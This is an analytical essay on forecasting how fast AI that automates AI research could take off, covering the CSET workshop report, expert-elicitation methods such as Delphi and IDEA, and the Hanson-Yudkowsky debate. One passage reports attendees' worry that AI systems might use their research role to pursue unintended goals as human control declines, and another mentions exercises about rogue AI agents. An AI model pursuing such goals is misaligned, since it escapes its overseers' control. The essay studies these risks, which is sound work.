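The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks. In the "expanding pie", the list keeps growing because each time AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

Toner compared this with the history of programming. Programmers no longer punch cards or write in low-level assembly code, and they have moved on to work that their predecessors could not have attempted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes one shift that might come next, in which AI does more of the research and people spend more time checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly.

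The comparison works only as long as people learn each new kind of task before AI does. Punch-card machines never took over the work that programmers moved on to. An AI system that learned unfamiliar work as quickly as people do could also take over the new tasks. People who expect a fast takeoff think this will happen.

Toner and colleagues present the four pictures as dynamics that "might be at play to different degrees" and do not say how many participants held each one, so the pictures are not a record of who believed what. They adapted their diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from a post that Kapoor published in September 2025, two months after the workshop, which suggests that the drafters were to some extent tidying up the discussion afterwards.

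### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Most participants with strong views belonged to either the fast or the slow camp. The slow camp expected progress to level off while AI still fell short of people in at least some key areas. Toner and colleagues found that both camps' assumptions let them explain why events will return to the course they expected, even after a surprise. Their report works through one example for each camp.

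#### Computer use

At the time of the workshop, the best AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can see this as a bottleneck and a sign that the models' general intelligence is limited, since almost any office worker can use them. Someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models only lack good software for controlling a computer, and that with it their performance would quickly catch up with their underlying ability.

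That reply is reasonable, and it predicts that the models will succeed once developers build good software. If they still failed, the fast side would have been wrong about the cause. But nobody in the example says how good the software must be or how long developers should get, so the fast side can treat each new failure as a reason to wait for better software. If the models succeed, the slow side can similarly decide that computer use was never the important bottleneck.

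Even years of AI failing at everyday tasks might not settle the disagreement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article that grew out of the workshop, members of both camps wrote that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

#### The rising share of automated tasks

In the other example, a person who expects fast progress points to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, and argues that as AI takes these over, it speeds up the work of automating the rest. A person who expects slow progress can reply that AI is taking the easy tasks first, the ones that are unusually simple to isolate, describe and grade. If the remaining tasks are of a different kind, rapid progress through the easy ones only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

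Figures that appeared after the workshop fit both the fast and slow accounts. Chan and colleagues relate Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. On the fast view, this growth means AI will soon do most of the work. On the slow view, Anthropic has automated the easiest quarter. If that quarter had taken up 26 percent of the staff's time and now took none, then by Amdahl's law research and development as a whole would go only about 35 percent faster.

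#### A wall that nobody can see yet

Toner and colleagues add that if nobody has yet run into a major bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether there is none or whether it has not yet started to slow research. Amdahl's law can be used to illustrate the problem. One forecaster might think AI will eventually do all of AI research, while another thinks a tenth of it will always need people. If automated work is again treated as instantaneous, both expect research to go twice as fast when AI does half the work and five times as fast when it does 80 percent. Their forecasts differ only after AI has taken over 90 percent of the work, when research is already going ten times as fast as before and there may be little time left to act on the answer.

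The example is extreme, because real forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach each share. If one forecaster expected 80 percent by 2027 and another expected it by 2045, they could learn something from when AI actually reached it. But the example does show how two careful people could watch the same data for years and both feel that it confirmed their views.

#### How well supported is the finding?

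According to the report, new data "may be insufficient" to resolve the conflict, and it "may be difficult" to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or rule one out. Participants still agreed that collecting indicators would be highly valuable.

Support for even this claim is fairly thin. Both examples describe what somebody "might" say. Toner and colleagues do not report showing participants contrary evidence and recording how far their views moved, so the finding rests on the organisers' impression of the discussion and on the logic of the examples. That logic is sound, but it shows only that people *can* keep their views despite contrary evidence. The published account leaves open how much evidence it would take to change the participants' minds.

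The division into two groups also covers only people with strong views. Toner herself stood somewhere in between. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked her about the possibility that AI progress levels off well above human ability, which he seldom heard discussed. She said this was close to her default expectation.

She also described a way of thinking about the dispute that she and her co-authors had left out of the report. If AI progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, one can ask how long the slow start lasts, how steep the middle is and how high the curve ends. Most people she hears on automated AI research expect either a short start, a steep climb and a high ceiling, or a long start, a gradual climb and a low ceiling. With two answers to each question there are eight combinations, but the debate is mostly about these two. It pays little attention to a steep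 climb to a low ceiling, which would bring a sudden shock and then stability, or a gradual climb to a high one, which would give society decades to adjust to something eventually very powerful.

### What participants agreed on

Toner and colleagues report "broad consensus" that scenarios like an intelligence explosion are possible and warrant preparation now. But participants differed widely on how likely such scenarios are and how they rank among the other risks and harms of AI.

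These two statements are compatible because "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both call it possible, and both can favour preparing if the preparations cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. The consensus is useful to a government deciding whether to pay attention to the subject, but much less useful for deciding how much money to spend or whether to accept measures that would slow AI down.

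The group also accepted that the leading companies already use their best models to help build better ones, and most attendees expected this use to grow. One successful machine learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself.

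Such stories show that people use the tools, but they are weak evidence of how much faster the whole research process goes. "Well-chosen" tasks are by definition the ones where AI does well, and Toner and colleagues themselves cite a study in which AI slowed developers down. Toner said on the podcast that reviewers of the draft who knew less about the subject raised similar doubts and mentioned a study that found that 95 percent of companies' AI pilot projects fail. Toner and colleagues answered in the report that researchers at AI companies are unusually well placed to benefit because they know what their models can and cannot do and can shape new models to suit their own work.

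Attendees also agreed that as AI did more of the research, people would probably understand and control less of it, and that faster progress would leave them less time to notice problems and respond. Several added a more speculative worry, that AI systems might use their role in research to pursue goals nobody intended.

The workshop did not produce strong policy recommendations. Attendees generally wanted AI companies to be more open about how far they have automated their research, but disagreed on whether governments should require disclosure and how much the public should see. Some who had worked in government said that companies were already willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could backfire if it led companies to let their lawyers decide what to disclose.

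### Would AI that is good at AI research be good at everything else?

Participants also disagreed about how well a system highly capable at AI research would do outside AI companies. Some found it obvious that such a system would have broad abilities and succeed at many other tasks. As Toner explained this view on The Cognitive Revolution, the system could train another model to do any task, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others thought that skill at AI research would be far from enough. They thought the system might still struggle to design new biological molecules or predict how foreign leaders will react to a policy, because it would have to observe what happens in the real world.

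This disagreement is separate from the one about speed, and Toner and colleagues trace much of it to two narrower questions. The first is about sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task. If a system needs a lot, somebody has to collect that data in each new field. OpenAI already has engineers who work directly with customers, and during a collaboration with the tractor maker John Deere they worked with farmers in Iowa. A company that had fully automated its own research might still need many such projects before its systems could do much in farming, medicine or manufacturing.

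The other question is how much a field depends on serial experiments, where researchers must finish one before they can design the next. Adding researchers does little to speed these up. If a problem takes ten rounds of trial and error and each round lasts a year, a million AI researchers working in parallel will still need about ten years, unless they find a way to skip some rounds.

Drug development shows why that can be hard. Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment and spoke on the same podcast, said that a drug may prove toxic within seconds or only after months or years, and that the effect can depend on the dose and the species. For now, the only way to find out is to observe a living body. Mahajan said that tens of thousands of doctoral students already produce good ideas in biology, but nobody can afford to test most of them.

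Some fields have ways around the problem. Developers already train many robots in simulation, and some materials scientists have begun to use automated laboratories. The podcast's other host, Prakash, suggested that better algorithms could also get more out of existing equipment. Engineers did this with DSL, which carried broadband over old copper telephone lines. Toner agreed that this would work in some cases but not in others, such as a ship built in the 1960s, which no algorithm can turn into a new one.

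If AI systems learn new tasks from little data and can avoid slow experiments, full automation of AI research could affect the whole economy soon afterwards. If they can't, the wider effects will come after a delay that governments could use to respond. This part of the dispute looks easier to investigate than takeoff speed, because researchers can measure how much data a model needs for a new task, or how well training in simulation carries over to the real world, before AI research is fully automated.

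### How much of the consensus came from the invitations and the drafting?

People who agree to spend a day and a half discussing automated AI research probably take the subject more seriously than most experts do. Someone who considers an intelligence explosion absurd has little reason to attend, and organisers have little reason to invite them. Toner and colleagues do not say how they chose participants or who declined.

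The consensus that action is needed now depends more on who was invited than the consensus that an intelligence explosion is possible. Many experts who would never attend such a meeting might still grant the possibility, since that commits them to very little. But an expert who would rather see governments concentrate on present-day harms from AI could agree that an explosion is possible without agreeing that it should be a priority now.

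Drafting may have strengthened the consensus further. Larsen, a well-known advocate of the fast view, signed the report and approved its final wording, while Kapoor, his best-known opponent at the workshop, didn't sign it and had no part in writing it. The report also mixes participants' views with its authors' recommendations, so readers can't always tell whether a suggestion came from the discussion or from the drafters. One example is the suggestion that the United States might gather intelligence on automated research inside foreign AI companies.

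There are reasons not to make too much of this. The authors say Kapoor was absent because he was unable to take part. They mention no dissent, and they used his diagrams. Newman, who signed as an organiser or lead drafter, wrote the essay they cite for the slow side's argument that the tasks AI is now automating differ from the rest. In the Asterisk article, Kapoor also endorsed something close to the consensus, agreeing with Larsen that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should look out for one.

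The invitations may have shaped the reported disagreement even more than they shaped the agreement. Organisers who invite people who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* should expect to find two camps. Toner had already treated AI that improves AI as an open dispute in a talk before the workshop, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, and she said after the workshop that the organisers knew "going in" that perspectives were very different. The members' publications show that the two camps exist, but the workshop cannot show how experts in general divide between them, or how many belong to neither.

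### How others used the report

The first news coverage presented only one side of the disagreement. CSET gave the report exclusively to the news site Axios, whose article *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) presented the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming. Toner and colleagues had attributed that view to "some observers" and also described the view that AI is a mundane extension of existing software tools. Axios also used "recursive self-improvement" to mean models that keep learning after training, which is different from AI systems doing AI research.

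Toner kept discussing automated research in the press, including with TIME that August, as CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) records. Researchers have mostly used the report as a starting point for collecting better data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite it and propose 14 metrics, such as how companies divide their computing power and how researchers spend their time.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. A policy report from IFP then examined their case and proposed 23 measures. It draws on the workshop report for the claim that each new generation of models takes over more research tasks and for a list of ways human oversight could weaken. Khan co-wrote both reports, so this was not an entirely independent endorsement. But the IFP report kept the uncertainty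 that Axios had dropped, acknowledging that full automation might only continue the current trend.

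## How can a workshop collect and combine expert judgments?

In the group procedures with the best record, experts answer a precise question in private, look at one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. As far as the published accounts show, neither the Oxford nor the Georgetown workshop did this. Other researchers have applied these procedures to risks from AI, but apparently not to takeoff speed. The closest attempt is a pilot survey of 18 people.

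### Open discussion and one-off polls

In an open discussion, participants talk, a rapporteur takes notes, and somebody turns the notes into a report. This works well when the right questions are still unclear. A questionnaire could have produced the four pictures of research automation in the report by Toner and colleagues only if its designers had already thought of them. But participants do not form their views independently, because people who speak early or have a high reputation can sway the rest. The report also depends on what its drafters noticed and considered important.

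Separate interviews avoid the first problem. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers one at a time in August and September 2025. They sorted the answers into categories, partly with an AI model, which let them publish counts. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves. The researchers disagreed about how soon and how quickly this would happen, but Field, Douglas and Krueger did not express those differences as probabilities.

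A one-off poll is easy to run and gives quiet participants as much weight as talkative ones. The average of many separate answers is also usually more accurate than a typical individual's. But a poll doesn't record people's reasoning, and organisers can't easily recover it afterwards by looking for patterns in the replies. Sandberg and Bostrom compared about 120 pairs of answers from the Oxford poll and noted that about six would look related by chance. Only three links remained after they corrected for this.

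### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a group without the social pressure of a meeting. A typical study has four steps:

1. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously. In the classical version, they first suggest which questions it should contain.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range of the middle half, ideally with the reasons members gave.
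3. Members answer again. Since nobody knows who said what, they can change their minds without embarrassment.
4. The organisers repeat the process until the answers settle, usually after two or three rounds, and take the final mean or median as the group's judgment.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that had tested Delphi. It was more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. Only five of the 12 favourable studies found a clear improvement, while the other seven gave qualified support. One of those seven found that Delphi helped people predict when an event would happen but not whether it would. Many of the tests used students or questions about facts such as the diameter of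 Jupiter, so the tally is little evidence of how well experts would forecast an unprecedented event.

The kind of feedback participants get affects how they revise their answers. In one experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants only the group's averages, some only the other members' reasons, and some no feedback. Participants who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to make them more accurate. Those who saw averages changed their answers more, but did not tend to get closer to the truth. Agreement in a late round can therefore be a sign of conformity. Rowe and Wright advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when members have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts, as is plausibly the case with the fast and slow camps.

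In the largest recent Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025. On average, the panel gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The dangerous-capabilities category includes skill at developing AI, but also deception, weapons design and several other abilities, so the panel's view of takeoff speed can't be inferred from this estimate. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could push some risks above or below the 10 percent line they use for comparison.

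### Adding a conversation

The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi that lets participants talk between rounds. The letters stand for its four steps:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how likely the range is to contain the truth.
- **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. Participants compare evidence and check whether they read the question in the same way. They do not try to agree.
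- **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers by a formula.

A workshop can ask experts for their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess, because people who start with a central figure tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish the divers would find on one reef and how warm the water would get. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the answers once the events had happened. The groups' pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first, partly because the discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording. *Bioengineering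 horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has helped people predict which scientific findings other researchers would be able to reproduce. Researchers could check all these forecasts fairly soon, but they can't do the same for forecasts about what will follow full automation.

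Researchers have used IDEA to study AI, though apparently not takeoff speed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts it for estimating the steps by which AI could cause harm, and uses the median so that a few extreme answers do not dominate. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to hacking and shows how quickly the work grows. One model of a ransomware attack had ten uncertain factors, and experts had to judge each at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and a written reason for every estimate. The process took weeks or months.

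A workshop on takeoff speed would need far fewer estimates. Participants could answer five or six questions before they arrived, spend a day on the ones they disagreed on most, and answer again before leaving.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Delphi and IDEA normally count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers choose these questions from the experts' field. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Each expert answers with a central estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The organisers then score how often the expert's ranges contain the truth and how narrow they are. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and an expert whose ranges miss far too often gets a weight of zero.

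Suppose one expert's 90 percent ranges contain the answers to nine of ten test questions, while another's contain only five. If each of the second expert's ranges really had a 90 percent chance of containing the answer, five or fewer would do so only about once in 600 tries. The second expert's judgment would therefore get almost no weight on the question that matters, regardless of reputation.

If a workshop tests its experts, the test needs to be fair. In *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, 18 experts answered 15 test questions before a two-day workshop. The workshop began with a debate about whether those questions were appropriate. The two experts who had helped write them could not take part in the estimates.

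Evidence on the method's accuracy is favourable but disputed. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as showing that weighting experts by performance can improve a group's judgment further. Rowe and Wright recommend weighting experts equally, because good past results may be luck or may come from a different kind of problem. They also found that experts' ratings of their own expertise are an unreliable substitute for a test.

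Nobody seems to have used Cooke's method on takeoff speed, and it is hard to see what the test questions would be, since there are no past intelligence explosions to ask about. The closest available questions are about short-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks these in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and skilled forecasters. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted the best AI system would score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

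Cooke's method would give more weight to experts who had expected such a result, but it is unclear whether they would deserve that extra weight on questions about takeoff speed. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so a jump from 14 to 33 percent means solving about three more. A person could also correctly expect AI to master programming tests quickly and still be wrong about whether automated research compounds.

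### Playing out a takeoff

In a scenario exercise, facilitators assign participants roles and describe a developing situation. The participants decide what to do, the facilitators tell them what happens next, and everyone discusses the result afterwards. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act for governments, such as those of the United States and China, and for competing AI companies. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play.

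RAND has run several exercises set shortly after the arrival of very advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as a cabinet facing an AI-enabled crisis.

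Exercises like these can show things that a questionnaire misses, such as two ministries each assuming that the other will act, or a decision that takes longer than the crisis allows. They are poor evidence about takeoff speed, because a game's designers usually decide how fast its AI improves. If the rules make AI superhuman on the third turn, the players learn what it would be like to face a fast takeoff but don't learn how likely one is. In the RAND exercises, participants respond to a crisis that is already part of the scenario.

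No study appears to have measured whether scenario exercises make forecasts more accurate. Organisers could easily test this by asking players for the same private probabilities before and after the game. If players gave a fast takeoff a higher probability after a game whose rules assumed one, that would suggest the game had persuaded them without giving them any evidence.

### How wording decides the result

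All these procedures depend on how the question is worded. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 American survey in which 96 percent of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 percent did when the question specified letting radicals hold meetings. Answers to vague and precise questions about takeoff could differ just as much.

Even a shared definition may be confusing. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that in an intelligence explosion, AI develops better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But in ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If someone expects AI to keep doubling in ability every four months, their forecast fits "exponential growth" but not "faster than the last time".

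A usable question needs a start point, an end point, a measure and a date by which somebody can settle it. The earlier example with the returns parameter *r*, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months, shows how much these choices matter. A year after full automation, efficiency has grown about 68-fold if *r* is 2, eightfold if *r* is 1 and fourfold if *r* is 0.5. Three people who were each certain of one of these values would answer as follows:

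| "Will software efficiency grow this much within 12 months?" | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3-fold | yes | yes | yes |
| At least 10-fold | yes | no | no |
| At least 100-fold | no | no | no |

With a threshold of 3 or 100, the three people would seem to agree, although one expects progress to accelerate and another expects it to peter out. Only the middle threshold reveals their disagreement. The answers are just as sensitive to the period. If the organisers allowed 13 months instead of 12, the person who believes *r* is 2 would switch to "yes" on the hundredfold question.

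Participants may also measure takeoff from different starting points. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines an early milestone, the "superhuman coder", as a system that lets a company use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast. Such a system need not be able to choose which experiments to run. If one participant starts the clock there and another starts it when AI can do all of AI research, they could give different figures even if they expect the same course of events.

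"Will takeoff be fast?" could then become:

*Suppose that before 2035 a panel named in advance agrees that one company's AI systems can do all of its AI research without human help. What is the probability that within 12 months of that decision, the company's software will do at least ten times as much useful work with the same computing power, on a fixed set of tasks?*

Participants who disagree about this version are at least disagreeing about the same thing, but it still has weaknesses. The company might keep its results secret, and a fixed set of tasks could miss abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether.

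#### A pilot on faster AI progress

In 2025, METR and FRI surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in forecasting contests (METR, *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration*, 2025). The organisers asked whether effective compute, which counts both additional computing power and better algorithms, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean AI progress had become three times as fast.

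The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When they assumed that AI had come to outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. METR concluded that seeing this ability would resolve most of the disagreement. Most of the change came from the superforecasters, and with so few respondents, one or two people could shift either group's median.

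The question has an exact measure and a deadline, but the period it covers does not start at full automation. A low answer could therefore mean that automated research will not speed up progress much, or only that automation will come after 2029. Respondents also interpreted the question differently despite its precision. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would imply AI as capable as people in all areas, while the superforecasters were divided on this.

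#### Who decides what happened?

Making an answer checkable can distort it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that "rapid" would best describe AI progress by 2030. The survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much that percentage can differ from the probability an expert assigns to "rapid" progress.

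A participant who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely might expect about 90 percent of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and about 20 percent if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is then roughly 35 percent, although the participant's belief about AI is still 23 percent. If the organisers score predictions of this share by the square of the error, the best answer is that expected share. If they score by the size of the error, the best answer drops to about 20 percent, because large errors are penalised less heavily and it makes sense to bet on the likelier outcome, which is no rapid progress.

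FRI corrected the report and defended the format, arguing that people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", while anyone can count a panel's votes. titotal suggested asking respondents for both their own probability and a forecast of the panel's verdict. A workshop on takeoff speed could do the same, since its questions will often need a panel to settle them.

### What an average hides

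After collecting the answers, a workshop can combine them in two ways, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains. The members can talk until they agree on a figure, or the organisers can apply a formula. A formula is quicker and puts nobody under pressure to agree, but it always produces a number, even if that number matches nobody's view.

If five of ten participants put the chance of an intelligence explosion within a year of full automation at 5 percent and the other five put it at 90 percent, the mean is 47.5 percent. The median is also 47.5 percent, because it lies halfway between the two middle answers.

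Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, they convert each probability to odds, so that 5 percent becomes 1 to 19 and 90 percent becomes 9 to 1. They then multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root, which gives about 0.69 to 1, or 41 percent. The result is lower than the arithmetic mean because 5 percent is further from even odds than 90 percent.

The formulas also react differently when an eleventh person joins one of the camps:

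| Formula | Ten participants | One more says 5% | One more says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47.5% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 40.8% | 35.3% | 46.5% |
| Median | 47.5% | 5% | 90% |

The median is popular because one extreme answer barely affects it. But when a group is almost evenly split, the choice of a single participant can move the median from one camp's view to the other's.

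The best formula for combining judgments depends on why people disagree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a simple average works well if everyone has much the same information and makes random mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. If each person knows something the others don't, the formula has to pool that knowledge, which may mean giving an answer more extreme than the average. Neither case fits two camps that have read the same papers but hold different theories of how research works. If one camp says 5 percent, the other says 90 percent, and one of their theories is right, the right answer is probably near one of those figures rather than their average of 47.5 percent.

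A reader who sees only the average cannot distinguish this group from ten people who all say 47.5 percent. The same problem arises with real surveys. In the LEAP survey, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

#### Splitting the question

Organisers can learn more by splitting the question into two steps. For an explosion to happen within a year, full automation must first make AI research much faster, say three times as fast, and that speedup must then lead to further speedups. Participants can estimate the probability of the first step, then the probability of the second assuming the first has happened. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an explosion.

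| | Research becomes at least 3 times as fast | If so, it compounds into an explosion within the year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast group | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Slow group | 90% | 5.5% | 5% |

The groups almost agree on the first question, whether AI can speed up research, so their dispute is about the second, whether that speed-up compounds. If they swapped answers to the first question, the fast group's total would fall only to about 86 percent and the slow group's would stay at about 5 percent. If they swapped answers to the second, each group's total would be close to the other's original total. Another session on the first question would therefore be a waste of time, and the organisers should instead ask what, if anything, stops the speed-up from compounding.

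Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* divides the subject similarly. It estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and gives about a 60 percent chance that progress then accelerates further. It considers separately how far AI software is from its limits. A workshop could ask participants for their own figures on each part.

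Splitting a question also has risks. Rowe and Wright regard it as unresolved whether breaking a judgment into simpler ones makes it more accurate. People may overestimate the probability of each step, or forget that the later steps assume the earlier ones have happened. An explosion might also happen by a route the organisers left out. Organisers can check the split by also asking for the overall probability, showing participants any mismatch, and letting them decide which answer to change. Even if splitting the question does not improve the forecast, it can help the group decide what to discuss next.

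### Can anyone forecast something this distant?

The most basic objection is that careful procedures cannot produce knowledge that nobody has. Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft of a 2012 book chapter, that methods of expert elicitation "have not proven useful for long-term forecasting". Weather forecasters learn to give accurate probabilities because they find out every day whether it rained. Someone who forecasts takeoff speed may wait decades for a result and will get only one. Without feedback, experts can't correct their mistakes, and organisers can't tell whose judgment deserves weight.

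Rowe and Wright's review, one of the works they cite for this claim, supports it only in part. It reports that expertise is of limited value in forecasting change, but also finds that structured groups usually do better than meetings or simple averages. So even if long-range forecasts are poor, the procedure can still improve some of them.

Tetlock and colleagues offer more direct evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The researchers compared the forecasts with the outcomes known by 2022 using the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

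| Topic | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than non-specialists, and better than a formula that was given in advance how often countries would acquire such weapons. Specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists, though both groups beat the equivalent formula. So forecasts up to 25 years ahead can be informative, and expertise helps on some subjects but not others.

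The study was small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that gave forecasters a fair chance, where change is rare and the warning signs are well known. A specialist in 1988 could see that Pakistan had a weapons programme and Iceland did not. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters have no comparable cases to learn from. The results refute the claim that long-range forecasting is always useless, but they give little reason to trust a particular estimate of takeoff speed.

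A better defence of elicitation is that the alternative is worse. Salamon and Muehlhauser themselves accept that people have to act on some estimate, whether or not they state it. A government that makes no plans for a fast takeoff is acting as if the probability were low. If officials are going to rely on experts' opinions anyway, private answers to a clear question, published with the reasons and the full range of estimates, are a better guide than the impression left by the most persuasive speaker at a meeting.

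Organisers can also get some of the missing feedback by adding questions whose answers will be known within a year or two. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought choose such questions together and stake their reputations on the answers, a form of adversarial collaboration. For the ten imaginary participants, the useful questions would be about the second step, such as whether a laboratory that has doubled its research speed with AI takes more or less time to double it again.

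## What happens when opponents look for the source of their disagreement?

Opponents in the takeoff debate have repeatedly tried to work out why they disagree. These attempts have usually clarified the disagreement but left forecasts much the same. Several opponents looked for cruxes, narrower questions on which two people differ and whose answer would change at least one person's mind on the main question. When forecasts did change, people often credited recent events rather than their opponents' arguments.

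### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expected AI to become vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Hanson expected the change to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, according to Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

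Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which privately improves a set of tools, uses them to make better ones, and repeats this until it can take over most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to help itself build better ones. The team introduced the public to the computer mouse and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He asked why a small team of AIs should be an exception.

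Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to the crux of their disagreement within four days. Hanson listed factors that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead of the others, such as how easily rivals can copy it and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list after Hanson reworded a sentence, but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams do.

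They went on for weeks, and some of the later posts, such as "True Sources of Disagreement", were about the disagreement itself. In December, Hanson complained in "What Core Argument?" that there was not much of an argument to return to. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about 60 doublings of capability in roughly a week, or one every three hours. He wrote that hardly any economist or AI researcher would predict growth like that, and that the usual historical comparisons did not suggest it either.

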